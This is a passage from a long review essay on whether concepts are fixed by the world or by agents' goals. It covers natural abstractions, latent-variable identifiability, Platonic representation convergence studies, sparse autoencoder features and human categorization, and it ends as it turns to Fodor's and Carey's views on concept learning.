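Walsh and colleagues turned this into a method. Their agent solves a sample of tasks, finds which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that matters in at least one. It then learns new tasks using only those features. This partly answers the objection that an agent has to solve a problem before it can find the right abstraction, because the agent solves a few tasks without the abstraction and then needs less effort to learn many others.

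They illustrated it with a small grid world in which each state also had a colour and a counter, with d possible values each. Neither affected the best route, but the colour affected the value of one action that was never the best choice. Keeping all the action values required the agent to remember the colour, so the number of abstract states grew in proportion to d. Keeping only the best action and its value let the agent ignore both features, so the number of abstract states did not depend on d. Merging states by best action alone also discarded part of the agent's location, and planning with the resulting states failed in new tasks.

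*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* describes abstractions that are guaranteed to hold with high probability for tasks drawn from a given distribution. The guarantee depends on that distribution. If a feature matters in one task out of a hundred, an agent that samples 50 tasks has about a 60% chance of never encountering one where the feature matters.

How much detail an agent can ignore depends on what its tasks have in common. Suppose an agent records twenty yes-or-no features of each object. If all its tasks depend on the same three features, eight categories are enough. But if the tasks can have any pattern of payoffs, confusing any two kinds of object would lower the agent's payoff in some task, so it can't safely merge any of them.

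## Whether the world or the agent's purposes fix the concepts

Two people can examine the same mushrooms and have good reason to sort them differently, because one wants food and the other wants dye. Realists about concepts can accept this example, so it does not settle whether the world or the agent's purposes fix the concepts. Realists hold that the world supplies a limited stock of good concepts, and that an agent's goals only determine which of these it needs. Their opponents think that goals help determine the stock itself, so that an agent with an unusual goal could be right to use a concept that is no good to anyone else.

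Realists and their opponents both accept that one engineer may track a spinning gear's speed and another its temperature. They disagree about a machine that tracks only the temperature multiplied by the square of the speed. A realist expects hardly any goal to make this sensible, while an opponent thinks it depends entirely on what the machine is for.

### Natural kinds and natural properties

The philosopher Richard Boyd gave realists an account of natural kinds that doesn't require all the members to share an essence. He treats a natural kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers, for example, tend to have stripes, claws and a diet of meat. A particular tiger may lack any of these, but common descent and interbreeding keep the properties together in the species. This mechanism explains why we can generalize from some tigers to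 others.

Boyd's kinds fit the theory of natural latents well. If several groups of traits each reveal an animal's species, and the species accounts for most of the correlation between the groups, the species is approximately a natural latent. But Boyd's realism leaves some room for purposes. He held that a kind is natural relative to a discipline, because it has to suit the inferences that people in the discipline make.

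In 1983, David Lewis proposed that a few properties are *perfectly natural*. Things that share them really resemble each other, and together these properties are enough to describe the world completely. Physicists look for them, and mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. *Grue* is less natural than *green*, because its definition has to include green, blue and a time. In effect, the world fixes the language in which Lewis measures description length, and this settles the weights that the ugly duckling theorem leaves open.

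This explains what could make one concept better than another, but not how anyone could tell which is better. A definition of *dog* in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long, but so would the definitions of countless arbitrary classes of animals, and it is hard to know whether the definition of *dog* would be shorter. A child who has met three dogs has no access to such definitions.

### Summaries that serve almost any goal

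Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a realist claim about concepts that learners can find. It holds that the world allows short summaries of complicated things, and that many different kinds of agents will come to use the same ones. Wentworth argues that noise wipes out most details before they can affect anything an agent cares about. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but the movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict. The same is true for most other goals the mouse might have.

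The argument can be made exact. Let O be what an agent observes now, and suppose its payoff U depends only on its action, a, and on some later state of affairs, Y. Let S be a summary of O that keeps everything O reveals about Y. The expected payoff of an action is then

E[U(a, Y) | O] = Σ U(a, y) P(y | O) = Σ U(a, y) P(y | S),

where the sums run over the values of Y. The last expression depends on O only through S. An agent that remembers just the summary can therefore choose as well as one that remembers everything, whatever its payoffs are.

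Suppose the closed house in the earlier fly example has four rooms, and an agent can distinguish 1,000 positions. If the agent cares where the fly will be in an hour, it only needs to know which room the fly is in now. With some goals it may need even less information. A cook, for example, may just need to know whether the fly is in the kitchen. There are 15 ways to sort four rooms into categories, whereas the number of ways to sort 1,000 positions has more than 1,900 digits. The world therefore rules out nearly all the ways to sort positions, and the agent's purpose determines which of the remaining 15 it uses.

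An agent's purposes also affect its concepts through the choice of Y. Someone trying to swat a fly cares where it will be in a tenth of a second, so its exact position matters.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, raised a similar point about gases, asking Wentworth whether pressure would still be a useful concept to an agent that cared only about the position of one particle. Wentworth replied that the particle's later position is part of the gas's later state. Because the motion is chaotic, an agent without extremely precise measurements can't predict that position any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow. If the agent cares about something it can't predict at all, such as a late digit of the position, it has no use for any summary.

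Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed. Better equipment can recover details that seemed lost. In 1950, for example, the physicist Erwin Hahn found that the combined magnetic signal from a sample's atomic nuclei could fade and then return after he used a second radio pulse to exploit details that had survived.

Wentworth answers that some goals give agents a reason to overcome such limits. Players who learn how to win a game only near its end do well to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools before then. An agent in that position should learn many concepts and be able to pick up new ones, as people did when they built cameras for infrared light. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments. Wentworth's answer narrows the hypothesis from a claim about all agents to a still substantial claim about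 capable agents with broad goals.

### One world, many sortings

The philosopher John Dupré holds that kinds are real but that there is no single best set of them, a view he calls *promiscuous realism*. In the botanical classification of his day, onions and garlic belonged to the lily family, but cooks and florists don't group them with lilies. Dupré holds that each classification reflects real similarities between plants, and that the botanist's has no special authority over the cook's.

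A realist could reply that the cook's kinds are real too. Onions and garlic share a family of sulphur compounds, which explains why they smell and taste alike, so they form a cluster with an underlying mechanism. Dupré and the realist would then disagree mainly about how many real kinds there are. If there is one for every possible interest, realism no longer rules out any grouping.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out that standard models of reinforcement learning define an agent's states first and add rewards afterwards, as if states were neutral descriptions of the world. It proposes instead that states are how an agent separates what matters to its goals from what doesn't, so neither states nor goals come first. On this view, two agents with different goals may never have the same data in the relevant sense.

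In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood tried to isolate the effect of goals with an imaginary game on a six-by-six board. Each square is black or white, and an agent can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square it is on. Agent A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Agent B scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the central four-by-four block. Both have to use short programs, so they can't list what to do for every square. Harwood expects A to form a concept of the top half and B a concept of the rim, although they differ only in their goals.

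The mutual information between the two concepts is zero, because ten of the 18 squares in each half, top and bottom, are on the rim.

Harwood argues that agents must also have similar senses, surroundings and memory limits to form the same concepts. For instance, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*. If the hypothesis covers only agents that are alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

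A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that similar goals are not necessary. Agents with narrow goals may use different subsets of the natural concepts, but generally capable agents should be able to use nearly all of them. An agent could do without these concepts, for example by simulating every particle, but this would take vastly more computation or data. Another commenter suggested putting A and B on the same board, so that A would need the concept of the rim to predict what B will do. This is a fair point about people, who have to predict each other all the time, but the rim is then worth knowing about only because someone has B's goal.

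The example is also less damaging than it looks, because the board has almost no structure for a concept to capture. The squares start with random colours, so seeing one gives no information about another, and the only natural latent is a constant. Any grouping has to come from the agents' goals. Suppose instead that the squares in each half always shared a starting colour, and that the agents saw only the square under the cursor and had few moves. B would then benefit from the concept of the top half too, since it could see one square there and work out which of the others it had to visit.

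Both agents also need to know the cursor's row and column. Every possible class of squares can be defined by rows and columns, so treating these as the natural concepts from which the agents construct the others would make any concept count as natural.

### What someone has to supply

All of the formal theories need some input besides data to derive concepts. Decision accounts need a utility function, natural latents need an agreed division into variables, and condensation needs a list of questions. Realists and their opponents disagree partly about how much the concepts change when these inputs change.

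Changing the utility function can completely change which concepts are best for an agent. The best one-bit sorting of the mushrooms for food shares no information with the best one for dye, and the same is true of the two concepts in Harwood's game.

An agent can't safely avoid relying on utility by choosing whichever categories it can predict best. If its only category is *mushroom*, it predicts perfectly which category it will meet next. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves that, in one example, an abstraction that merges two states with different best actions scores higher than the correct one, however the agent behaves. The agent's experience never reveals the mistake, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If the agent instead judges the same abstractions by how well they predict the value of actions, its loss grows only with roughly the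 square root of its experience. Judging them by how well they predict the full next state is also consistent, so the agent needs a target that doesn't depend on its own categories, but that target doesn't have to be a goal.

The choice of variables matters just as much for natural latents. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this one of the main points of their 2023 critique of the hypothesis. They considered two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Suppose each is about 10 metres from the point, give or take a random error of about a metre. If the variables are the two positions, the side is a one-bit natural latent. If the variables are instead the particles' midpoint and the gap between them, the midpoint still reveals the side, but the gap is close to zero on either side. When the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the midpoint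 and the gap are also independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.

Wentworth replied that physics already favours one division. Influences travel from place to place, and an agent's senses receive information from particular places, so it would be strange to use variables that combine distant regions. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because physicists often describe a system by its centre of mass and the distances from it.

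Locality is a good reason to prefer some variables when the subject is gears or gases, but other data have no spatial layout. *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology* (Godman, 2024) discusses the latent variables that psychologists use, such as intelligence and the "Big Five" personality traits. These variables classify and predict well, but they come largely from studies of differences between people, which conflicts with the common view that psychological kinds belong to individual persons. The same measurements of typing speed and mistakes, for example, can support different latent variables depending on whether they are compared across people or across days for one person. Across a group, the fastest typists may also make the fewest mistakes, which a latent variable for skill would explain. For one person on different days, typing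 faster may lead to more mistakes, and the latent variable would be haste.

### How questions divide information

In condensation, changing the questions has a more limited effect. Suppose two birdwatchers each report whether a bird is white and whether it is ringed, and that the two facts are independent and each equally likely to be true or false. The reports share two bits. If they are the only given variables, a perfect condensation puts both bits together, and nothing favours one way of separating them. Now add a third variable, the answer to whether the bird is ringed. That bit must go under all three variables, and the remaining bit under the two reports. If the third variable is instead the artificial feature *white if and only if ringed*, that feature goes under all three. The choice of third question changes how the reports' shared information is divided, but not the information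 itself.

This holds generally, as long as the longer list also has a perfect condensation. If we drop a question from a perfect condensation and combine the latents whose scopes no longer differ, the result is a perfect condensation of the remaining questions. Eisenstat's objectivity theorem implies that all perfect condensations of those questions match on what each group of them shares. A new question can therefore divide an old latent, but it can't change what the old questions had in common. It can also make a perfect condensation impossible, as the third variable does in the XOR example.

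This gives realists a good answer about the gear. Its two halves share a speed and a temperature. If the halves are the only variables, the natural latent is the pair of speed and temperature, and nothing in the theory separates them. But a second gear that meshes with the first shares only its speed, and the air around it shares only its temperature. When the two halves, the second gear and the air are all given variables, condensation puts speed and temperature in separate latent variables. It doesn't give temperature times the square of speed its own latent variable, because nothing else nearby shares just that quantity. Agents that take an interest in enough of their surroundings will find the same divisions, even if their goals differ.

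Demski remarks in *Condensation* that the mathematics doesn't reflect Eisenstat's preference for agreement between agents over objectivity, because it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents. *Elementary condensation* also takes the theory to imply that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data.

The word "objective" causes part of the difficulty. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* calls a concept more objective if we would expect agents with different implementations to use it. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat uses "objectivity" for theorems about approximate uniqueness. Neither use implies that the concept would be right for an agent with other questions. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski explains that the agents must agree that the given variables exist, though not about their values. The theorem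 is therefore compatible with Eisenstat's philosophy, since a set of latents can be correct relative to a list of questions that only some agents share, but it doesn't support that philosophy over a realist one, on which some lists are better than others.

### What later theorems have answered

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the main theorems of the natural abstraction hypothesis were, at the time, about the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but has no detectable effect in another galaxy, so a theorem about the limit might miss the concepts that people use. In a comment on Nate Soares's *A rough and incomplete review*, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases.

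The 2025 theorem by Wentworth and Lorell largely meets this objection, since it applies to two finite variables and measures the errors in bits. But it doesn't determine which distances or times matter, so the agent must still choose between the next tenth of a second and the next hour.

The objection about variables still stands, although Wentworth and Lorell now state the agreed division as an explicit assumption.

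Another objection was that the theory measures information and ignores how agents represent it. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original for anyone with unlimited computing power, but in practice it is useless without the key. Similarly, two agents could have latents that contain the same information and still be unable to translate between them. The newer theorems guarantee that a translation exists but not that anyone can compute it.

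Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that the theorems did not support the hypothesis's boldest claims, about what the world is like and what agents learn. This is still mostly true. We now know that an exact natural latent for a given pair of variables is unique up to relabelling, which somewhat supports the idea that natural concepts form a discrete set. But the theorems don't show that natural latents are common, or that agents with very different goals would learn them.

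### Relations that no single part reveals

Synergy poses a different problem for the hypothesis. Suppose a staircase has a light switch at each end, and the light is on when one switch is up and the other is down. Anyone who wants to control the light needs to know whether the switches match, which is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Yet if each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, this is the XOR example again, which has no natural latent. Decision accounts can handle this case because they group the switch positions by their effect on the light.

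Numbers raise the same difficulty. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, an agent can't tell from any one of them that there are three things.

One proposed repair is to require only that most small samples of the parts reveal the latent, as a small fraction of a dog's atoms might be enough to identify it as a dog. But cryptographers can divide a secret among a thousand people so that any 20 of them can reconstruct it and any 19 learn nothing, which meets this requirement without any part being informative on its own. Another repair is to compare observations from different times. If we don't know how someone wired the staircase, we could find out by watching the switches and the light for a few evenings in January, or for a few in February. The wiring is therefore approximately a natural latent between the records for the two months. This recovers the rule that connects the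 switches to the light, but the three variables still have no natural latent on a single evening. Synergy is a reason to doubt that redundancy captures all of the world's structure, though a realist could accept that without giving up realism.

### Evidence that could change minds

The hypothesis as people usually state it is hard to refute. If two agents don't share a concept, a defender can say that one of them isn't capable enough or doesn't need it yet. A fair test would specify the natural concepts in advance. Researchers could build an environment with known natural latents and train agents on the same observations but very different goals, each broad enough to require general skills. If the agents did equally well without those latents, and needed no more data or computation, realists would have a serious problem. The defender who replied to Harwood accepts that failure to converge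 across different goals would be one of the clearest refutations.

Harwood also discusses results that would support the hypothesis, such as one showing that small changes to an agent's goals make only small changes to its concepts. For a single decision, something like this is easy to prove. If no payoff changes by more than δ, categories that allowed the best choices before will still allow choices within 2δ of the best. But this has little bearing on goals as different as finding food and dyeing cloth.

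A stronger result would be that no agent can pursue a goal better than chance unless the goal involves natural concepts. Harwood's game is a counterexample to the unrestricted version, because B can get a perfect score although the rim is not a natural latent. But B can see and change every square, and agents rarely have that much control. In the house with the fly, an agent that wants to predict where the fly will be in an hour gains nothing from any concept finer than the room. A proof that most environments are like the house in this respect, for most possible goals, would weaken the case against realism.

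## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

If the world fixes the concepts, as realists hold, capable learners who study the same world should arrive at the same ones. Statisticians ask a narrower question about latent variables. A latent variable is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data has the same one, apart from harmless differences such as the units or the order of the variables.

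### Latents that the data leave open

Suppose Alice and Bob see pictures of a disc that varies in size and brightness. Alice's latents are the size, Z1, and the brightness, Z2, on scales that make them independent with a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Her model also has a function f that turns the two numbers into a picture. Bob's latents are

W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2.

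W1 is high for large, bright discs, and W2 is high for small, bright discs. Bob has rotated Alice's axes by 45 degrees. The probability density of Alice's latents is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so a rotation doesn't change it. Bob's latents are therefore independent and normal too. If his function undoes the rotation and then applies f, his model gives every picture the same probability as Alice's, so no number of pictures can distinguish the two models.

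Other distributions have the same problem. One can stretch any independent continuous latents until they are normal, rotate them and stretch them back, and an unrestricted nonlinear function can undo these changes to produce the same data. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that independent latents are identifiable if the function is linear and at most one latent is normal. His result doesn't cover pictures of a disc, because a picture is not a linear function of the disc's size.

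Alice and Bob have the same information, because either pair of latents determines the other. They differ in how they divide it, like the agents who recorded *ringed* and *white if and only if ringed*. The theorem about natural latents doesn't determine how agents divide the information. If two photographs show the same disc, its size and brightness together may be a natural latent between them, but Bob's pair is the same latent with different labels.

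### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

A learner can do better with several datasets that differ in the right way. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) treats a simple concept, such as brightness, as a direction in the space of latent variables, so each picture has a brightness value t. Someone makes a new dataset by keeping pictures whose brightness looks close to a target b. If these judgments have a normally distributed error with variance σ², the chance of keeping a picture is proportional to exp(−(b − t)²/2σ²).

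Now compare two such datasets, with targets b1 and b2. The log of the ratio between a picture's frequencies in the two is

(b1 − b2)t/σ² + a constant.

This ratio depends only on the pictures, so any two models of this form that fit both datasets must give the same ratio. Their values of t can therefore differ only in unit and zero point.

Rajendran and colleagues extend this to n concepts. The learner needs the original dataset and at least n + 1 filtered ones, but doesn't need to be told which concepts each filter used. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first without the second, and another on the second without the first. Seven datasets are typically enough to recover five concepts from a world with 1,000 latent dimensions, whereas most earlier results required about 1,000 datasets.

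The theorem worked well in simulations with two to four concepts. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that the training text of large language models is varied enough to meet the theorem's conditions, but they don't test this. In their experiment on a language model, they assume that the model has already learned truthfulness as a direction.

The other approach restricts the function that produces the data. Suppose each picture shows two discs side by side, with one latent controlling the left disc and another controlling the right. If Bob's latents are a rotation of these, each of them changes both discs. A rule that different concepts must affect different pixels would exclude his model.

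That rule is too strict for real scenes, where objects cast reflections on each other. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, replace it with the principle that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They measure complexity with derivatives:

- Latents with no interaction affect different pixels.
- Latents with at most first-order interaction may affect the same pixel, but the effect of one doesn't depend on the value of the other, so ∂²f/∂z1∂z2 = 0. Two lamps that light the same wall are an example, because their contributions add up.
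- With at most second-order interaction, the effect of one may depend on the other, but only in a simple way that makes the relevant third derivatives zero.

The theorem assumes that, for some order n up to 2, different concepts interact at most at order n, while the parts of any concept split in two interact at a higher order. A model that obeys the same limit can't reproduce the data if it spreads one concept over two of the model's concepts, because the interaction between the two parts would exceed the limit on interactions between concepts. Under some further technical conditions, every such model that fits the data must divide it into the same concepts.

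This result determines how learners separate one concept from another, but not which coordinates they use within each concept. For example, the size and brightness of a single disc jointly affect the same pixels, so the theory would normally treat them as parts of one concept, and Alice and Bob could still use different coordinates to describe it.

Brady and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Enforcing the conditions exactly takes too much computation for images, so they penalized a neural network for letting several groups of latents influence the same pixel. The penalized network scored 95% on flat shapes and 84% on rendered solids for how cleanly the groups separated, compared with 57% and 55% for an ordinary network. They didn't test attributes or events.

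### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers compare trained networks directly. A network represents each input as a point in a high-dimensional space, so they can check whether two networks place the same inputs close together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality. It argues that pictures and text are both projections of the same underlying events, and that larger networks trained on more tasks recover more of those events.

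The main measure uses pairs of images and captions. For each pair, a vision model finds the ten other images nearest to the image, and a language model finds the ten other captions nearest to the caption. The score is the average proportion of neighbours that the two lists share, where an image and a caption match if they come from the same pair. With 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

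Better language models had higher similarity scores with vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

They also gave a theoretical argument for convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. For an ideal network of this kind, the similarity between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

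log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If two events each fill 1% of moments and occur together in 0.1%, they coincide ten times as often as chance predicts. This is true whether one records the events as photographs or as sentences, so an ideal learner would find the same similarities in both.

The argument requires each kind of observation to distinguish every event, but real observations don't. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a belief in free speech is hard to convey in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information two sources share limits how far their representations can agree.

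### Later tests of the hypothesis

The size of a network can inflate its similarity scores. Networks with more dimensions look more alike on some measures even when they are unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, recomputing the best match each time, and counting only how far the real score exceeded the usual score for shuffled pairs.

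They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

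That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers for chance can remove a real trend, because the chance level rises with the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

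*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that networks also share a more global structure, the shortest tree of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, and every such tree includes those links. The shared tree therefore adds little evidence of convergence beyond the shared nearest neighbours.

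A more damaging criticism is that the score depends on the number of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so two models can score well if both group cars with cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many alternatives, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

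When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% at every size, the score for vision and language hardly changed. They conclude that the two share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their results on labelled photographs with long captions fit this conclusion less well. Agreement between vision and language on the arrangement of whole categories was 0.79, compared with at least 0.94 between vision models. Agreement on the order within categories was 77–85% of the level between vision models, so relative to that level the shortfall is about as large for broad categories as for details.

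Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced part of this to poor captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than detail. With good captions, some agreement scores passed 0.3, while two models of the same kind score about 0.5. But these tests again used 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about broad categories.

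Researchers also disagree about whether larger models will close the gap. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that this misalignment comes from the data and will persist at any scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) instead reports that networks approximately agree, up to a rotation, when compared in a space built from their derivatives. The two results needn't conflict, since the first compares the representations directly.

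Even perfect agreement up to a rotation would not solve the problem of Alice and Bob. Rotating all of a network's points preserves their distances and neighbours, so two networks could get the highest possible score even if one has a direction for size and the other has a direction for *large and bright*.

### Features of separately trained networks

Comparing the networks' features is a more direct way to compare their concepts. Sparse autoencoders extract features by assuming that only a few are active at once, which could pick out a single set of directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same network and data, changing only the random starting point. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features each and were trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared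 across runs.

The world, the data and the architecture were all the same, so none of them can explain that difference. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than as a list of the concepts it uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without having reproducible features. However, the instability may come from the autoencoders, and the network could still have definite concepts that they only partly recover.

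Other evidence is more favourable to shared features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes translating the activity of several language models into a common space and training a single autoencoder with 32,768 features there. The autoencoder kept 93.8–98.8% of the usefulness of autoencoders trained separately for each model, and also worked on a model not used in its training. For 590 features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated each one most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, which for two lists of 100 inputs means about 73 in common.

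This shows that one vocabulary can describe several networks with little loss. It is weaker evidence that the networks had the same concepts beforehand, because the translation into a common space may have helped create the match. Separate autoencoders produce different vocabularies even for the same network, so many other shared vocabularies might have worked as well.

### People and language models

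*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares human categories with those of language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s. People in those studies had rated how typical each item was of its category, with an orange, for example, rated a more typical fruit than a squash. Shani and colleagues grouped the same words by their positions in the representation spaces of more than 40 language models, using as many groups as there were human categories.

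The match between the groupings averaged about 0.45 for the models' basic word representations and about 0.55 for the best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. The models did much worse on typicality, where most had a correlation below 0.2 with human ratings. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable and reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

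Shani and colleagues also asked how well each set of categories balances compression against meaning. Their score, which is better when lower, is

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their category).

Shani and colleagues score models' groupings and human categories with a measure that has two terms. The first is the mutual information between an item, X, and its category, C. The second is large when a category contains items that are far apart. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

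However, this comparison favours the models, because it uses distances between word representations and the grouping method chooses groups that keep those distances small. People did not form their categories from these representations, so their categories would probably score worse even if they were ideal for human purposes. The colour-naming study described earlier used a measure based on human perception and found human categories close to the optimum.

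### Categories across cultures

People in different cultures often learn about the same world from quite different teachers. In New Guinea in the 1920s, the biologist Ernst Mayr counted 137 species of birds in an area where the local people had 136 names and confused only two similar species. In 1997, Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues compared how Itza' Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan sorted their local mammals. Both groups came fairly close to the scientific classification, but they used their categories differently. The students thought a disease more likely to affect all mammals if it affected very different ones, while the Maya relied more on what they knew about the animals' habitats and diets.

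Categories of man-made things vary more. Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, but they grouped them differently when naming them. The neural networks likewise shared a similarity structure without sharing all their categories. The greater variation for man-made things fits the idea that species form natural clusters and containers mostly don't. But people everywhere have similar senses and brains, so their agreement about birds doesn't show that a very different learner would find the same groups.

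### What could explain the agreement

At least three things could explain why neural networks agree. They may be learning about the same world, learning from data that people made, or learning in similar ways.

Human selection affects nearly all the data in these experiments. People decide what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, so a vision model and a language model may agree about cars partly because people treat cars as a category. Overlapping training sets could also help explain why two models of the same kind agree more than a vision model and a language model do. A realist can also explain this difference, since pictures and text reveal different parts of the world.

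The way networks learn also matters. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which most of the best-fitting solutions do not have matching representations. The usual training method, which makes many small random corrections, still leads separate networks to matching ones, so convergence in this model comes entirely from that method. Shi and colleagues likewise proved that the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs of another simple network, but several of their predictions failed in trained networks that don't meet their assumptions.

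Philosophers have also objected to inferring convergence on reality from agreement between representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they can't converge to reality, because reality is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the more modest reading that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. That reading is enough for most of the theories of concepts considered here, but it leaves open whether those statistics come from nature or from human habits.

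Two changes to the usual experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train networks on recordings that nobody had selected or described, such as video and sonar from machines that move at random. They could also give the same recordings to learners that differ much more in architecture and training method than current networks do. For each explanation, the table shows whether the agreement should persist after each change if that explanation alone were correct.

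| Explanation | Recordings without human selection | Very different learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Common world | Yes | Yes |
| Data made by people | No | Yes |
| Similar ways of learning | Yes | No |

The vision models that Huh and colleagues compared had different architectures and training objectives, which is some evidence against the narrowest version of the third explanation. But they were all neural networks trained on images that people chose.

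Koepke and colleagues partly tested one of the theory's conditions, that every observation distinguishes every event. When they gave each image several captions, or each caption several images, agreement between the networks fell, even when any correct match counted. They attribute the drop largely to the measure, which does not separate real disagreement from differences in how densely the items are packed. None of the comparisons of large networks tests whether two networks' latents satisfy mediation and redundancy, or whether their training data contain the filtered collections that Rajendran and colleagues require.

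That last condition would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train several networks on collections of pictures in which every filter on size also filters on brightness, and several more on collections that filter on size and brightness separately. The theorem guarantees a common direction for size only in the second group. If the networks in the first group shared a direction for size just as closely, something other than the variety of the data would have to explain it.

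## How concepts change, and what becomes of goals stated in them

A learner's concepts change after training. The learner may need a concept it lacks, or find that an old one draws a boundary in the wrong place. If it stated its goals in the old concepts, it must also work out what those goals mean in the new ones.

### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a truly new concept, or a language with more expressive power than the one they already have. Suppose someone learns that a *dax* is anything small or red. On the usual account, she considers hypotheses about the word's meaning and keeps the one that best fits the examples. But to consider "small or red" she must already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*, so the examples only help her match the word to an idea she could already form. A Bayesian learner is in the same position, since evidence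 can shift probability among the hypotheses the learner can already state but can't add ones it couldn't state.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) follows the argument through two later versions. In 1981 Fodor added that attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms nearly always fail. If *fox* and *carburetor* aren't combinations of simpler concepts, he concluded, a learner can't build them, so they must be innate. In 2008 he argued that nobody can learn even *green or triangular*, because anyone who can ask whether a word means "green or triangular" already has the concept. He allowed that experience might produce new concepts through some brute process in the brain, but he didn't count that as learning.

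*Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* (Deigan 2021) replies to Fodor by considering learners that generate their hypotheses at random. Such a learner may be able to state a hypothesis but have almost no chance of thinking of it again, unless it names the hypothesis the first time.

### Learning to count

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's premise that learners can only combine concepts they already have. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that children build systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started with, through a process she calls *Quinean bootstrapping*. Her main example is counting.

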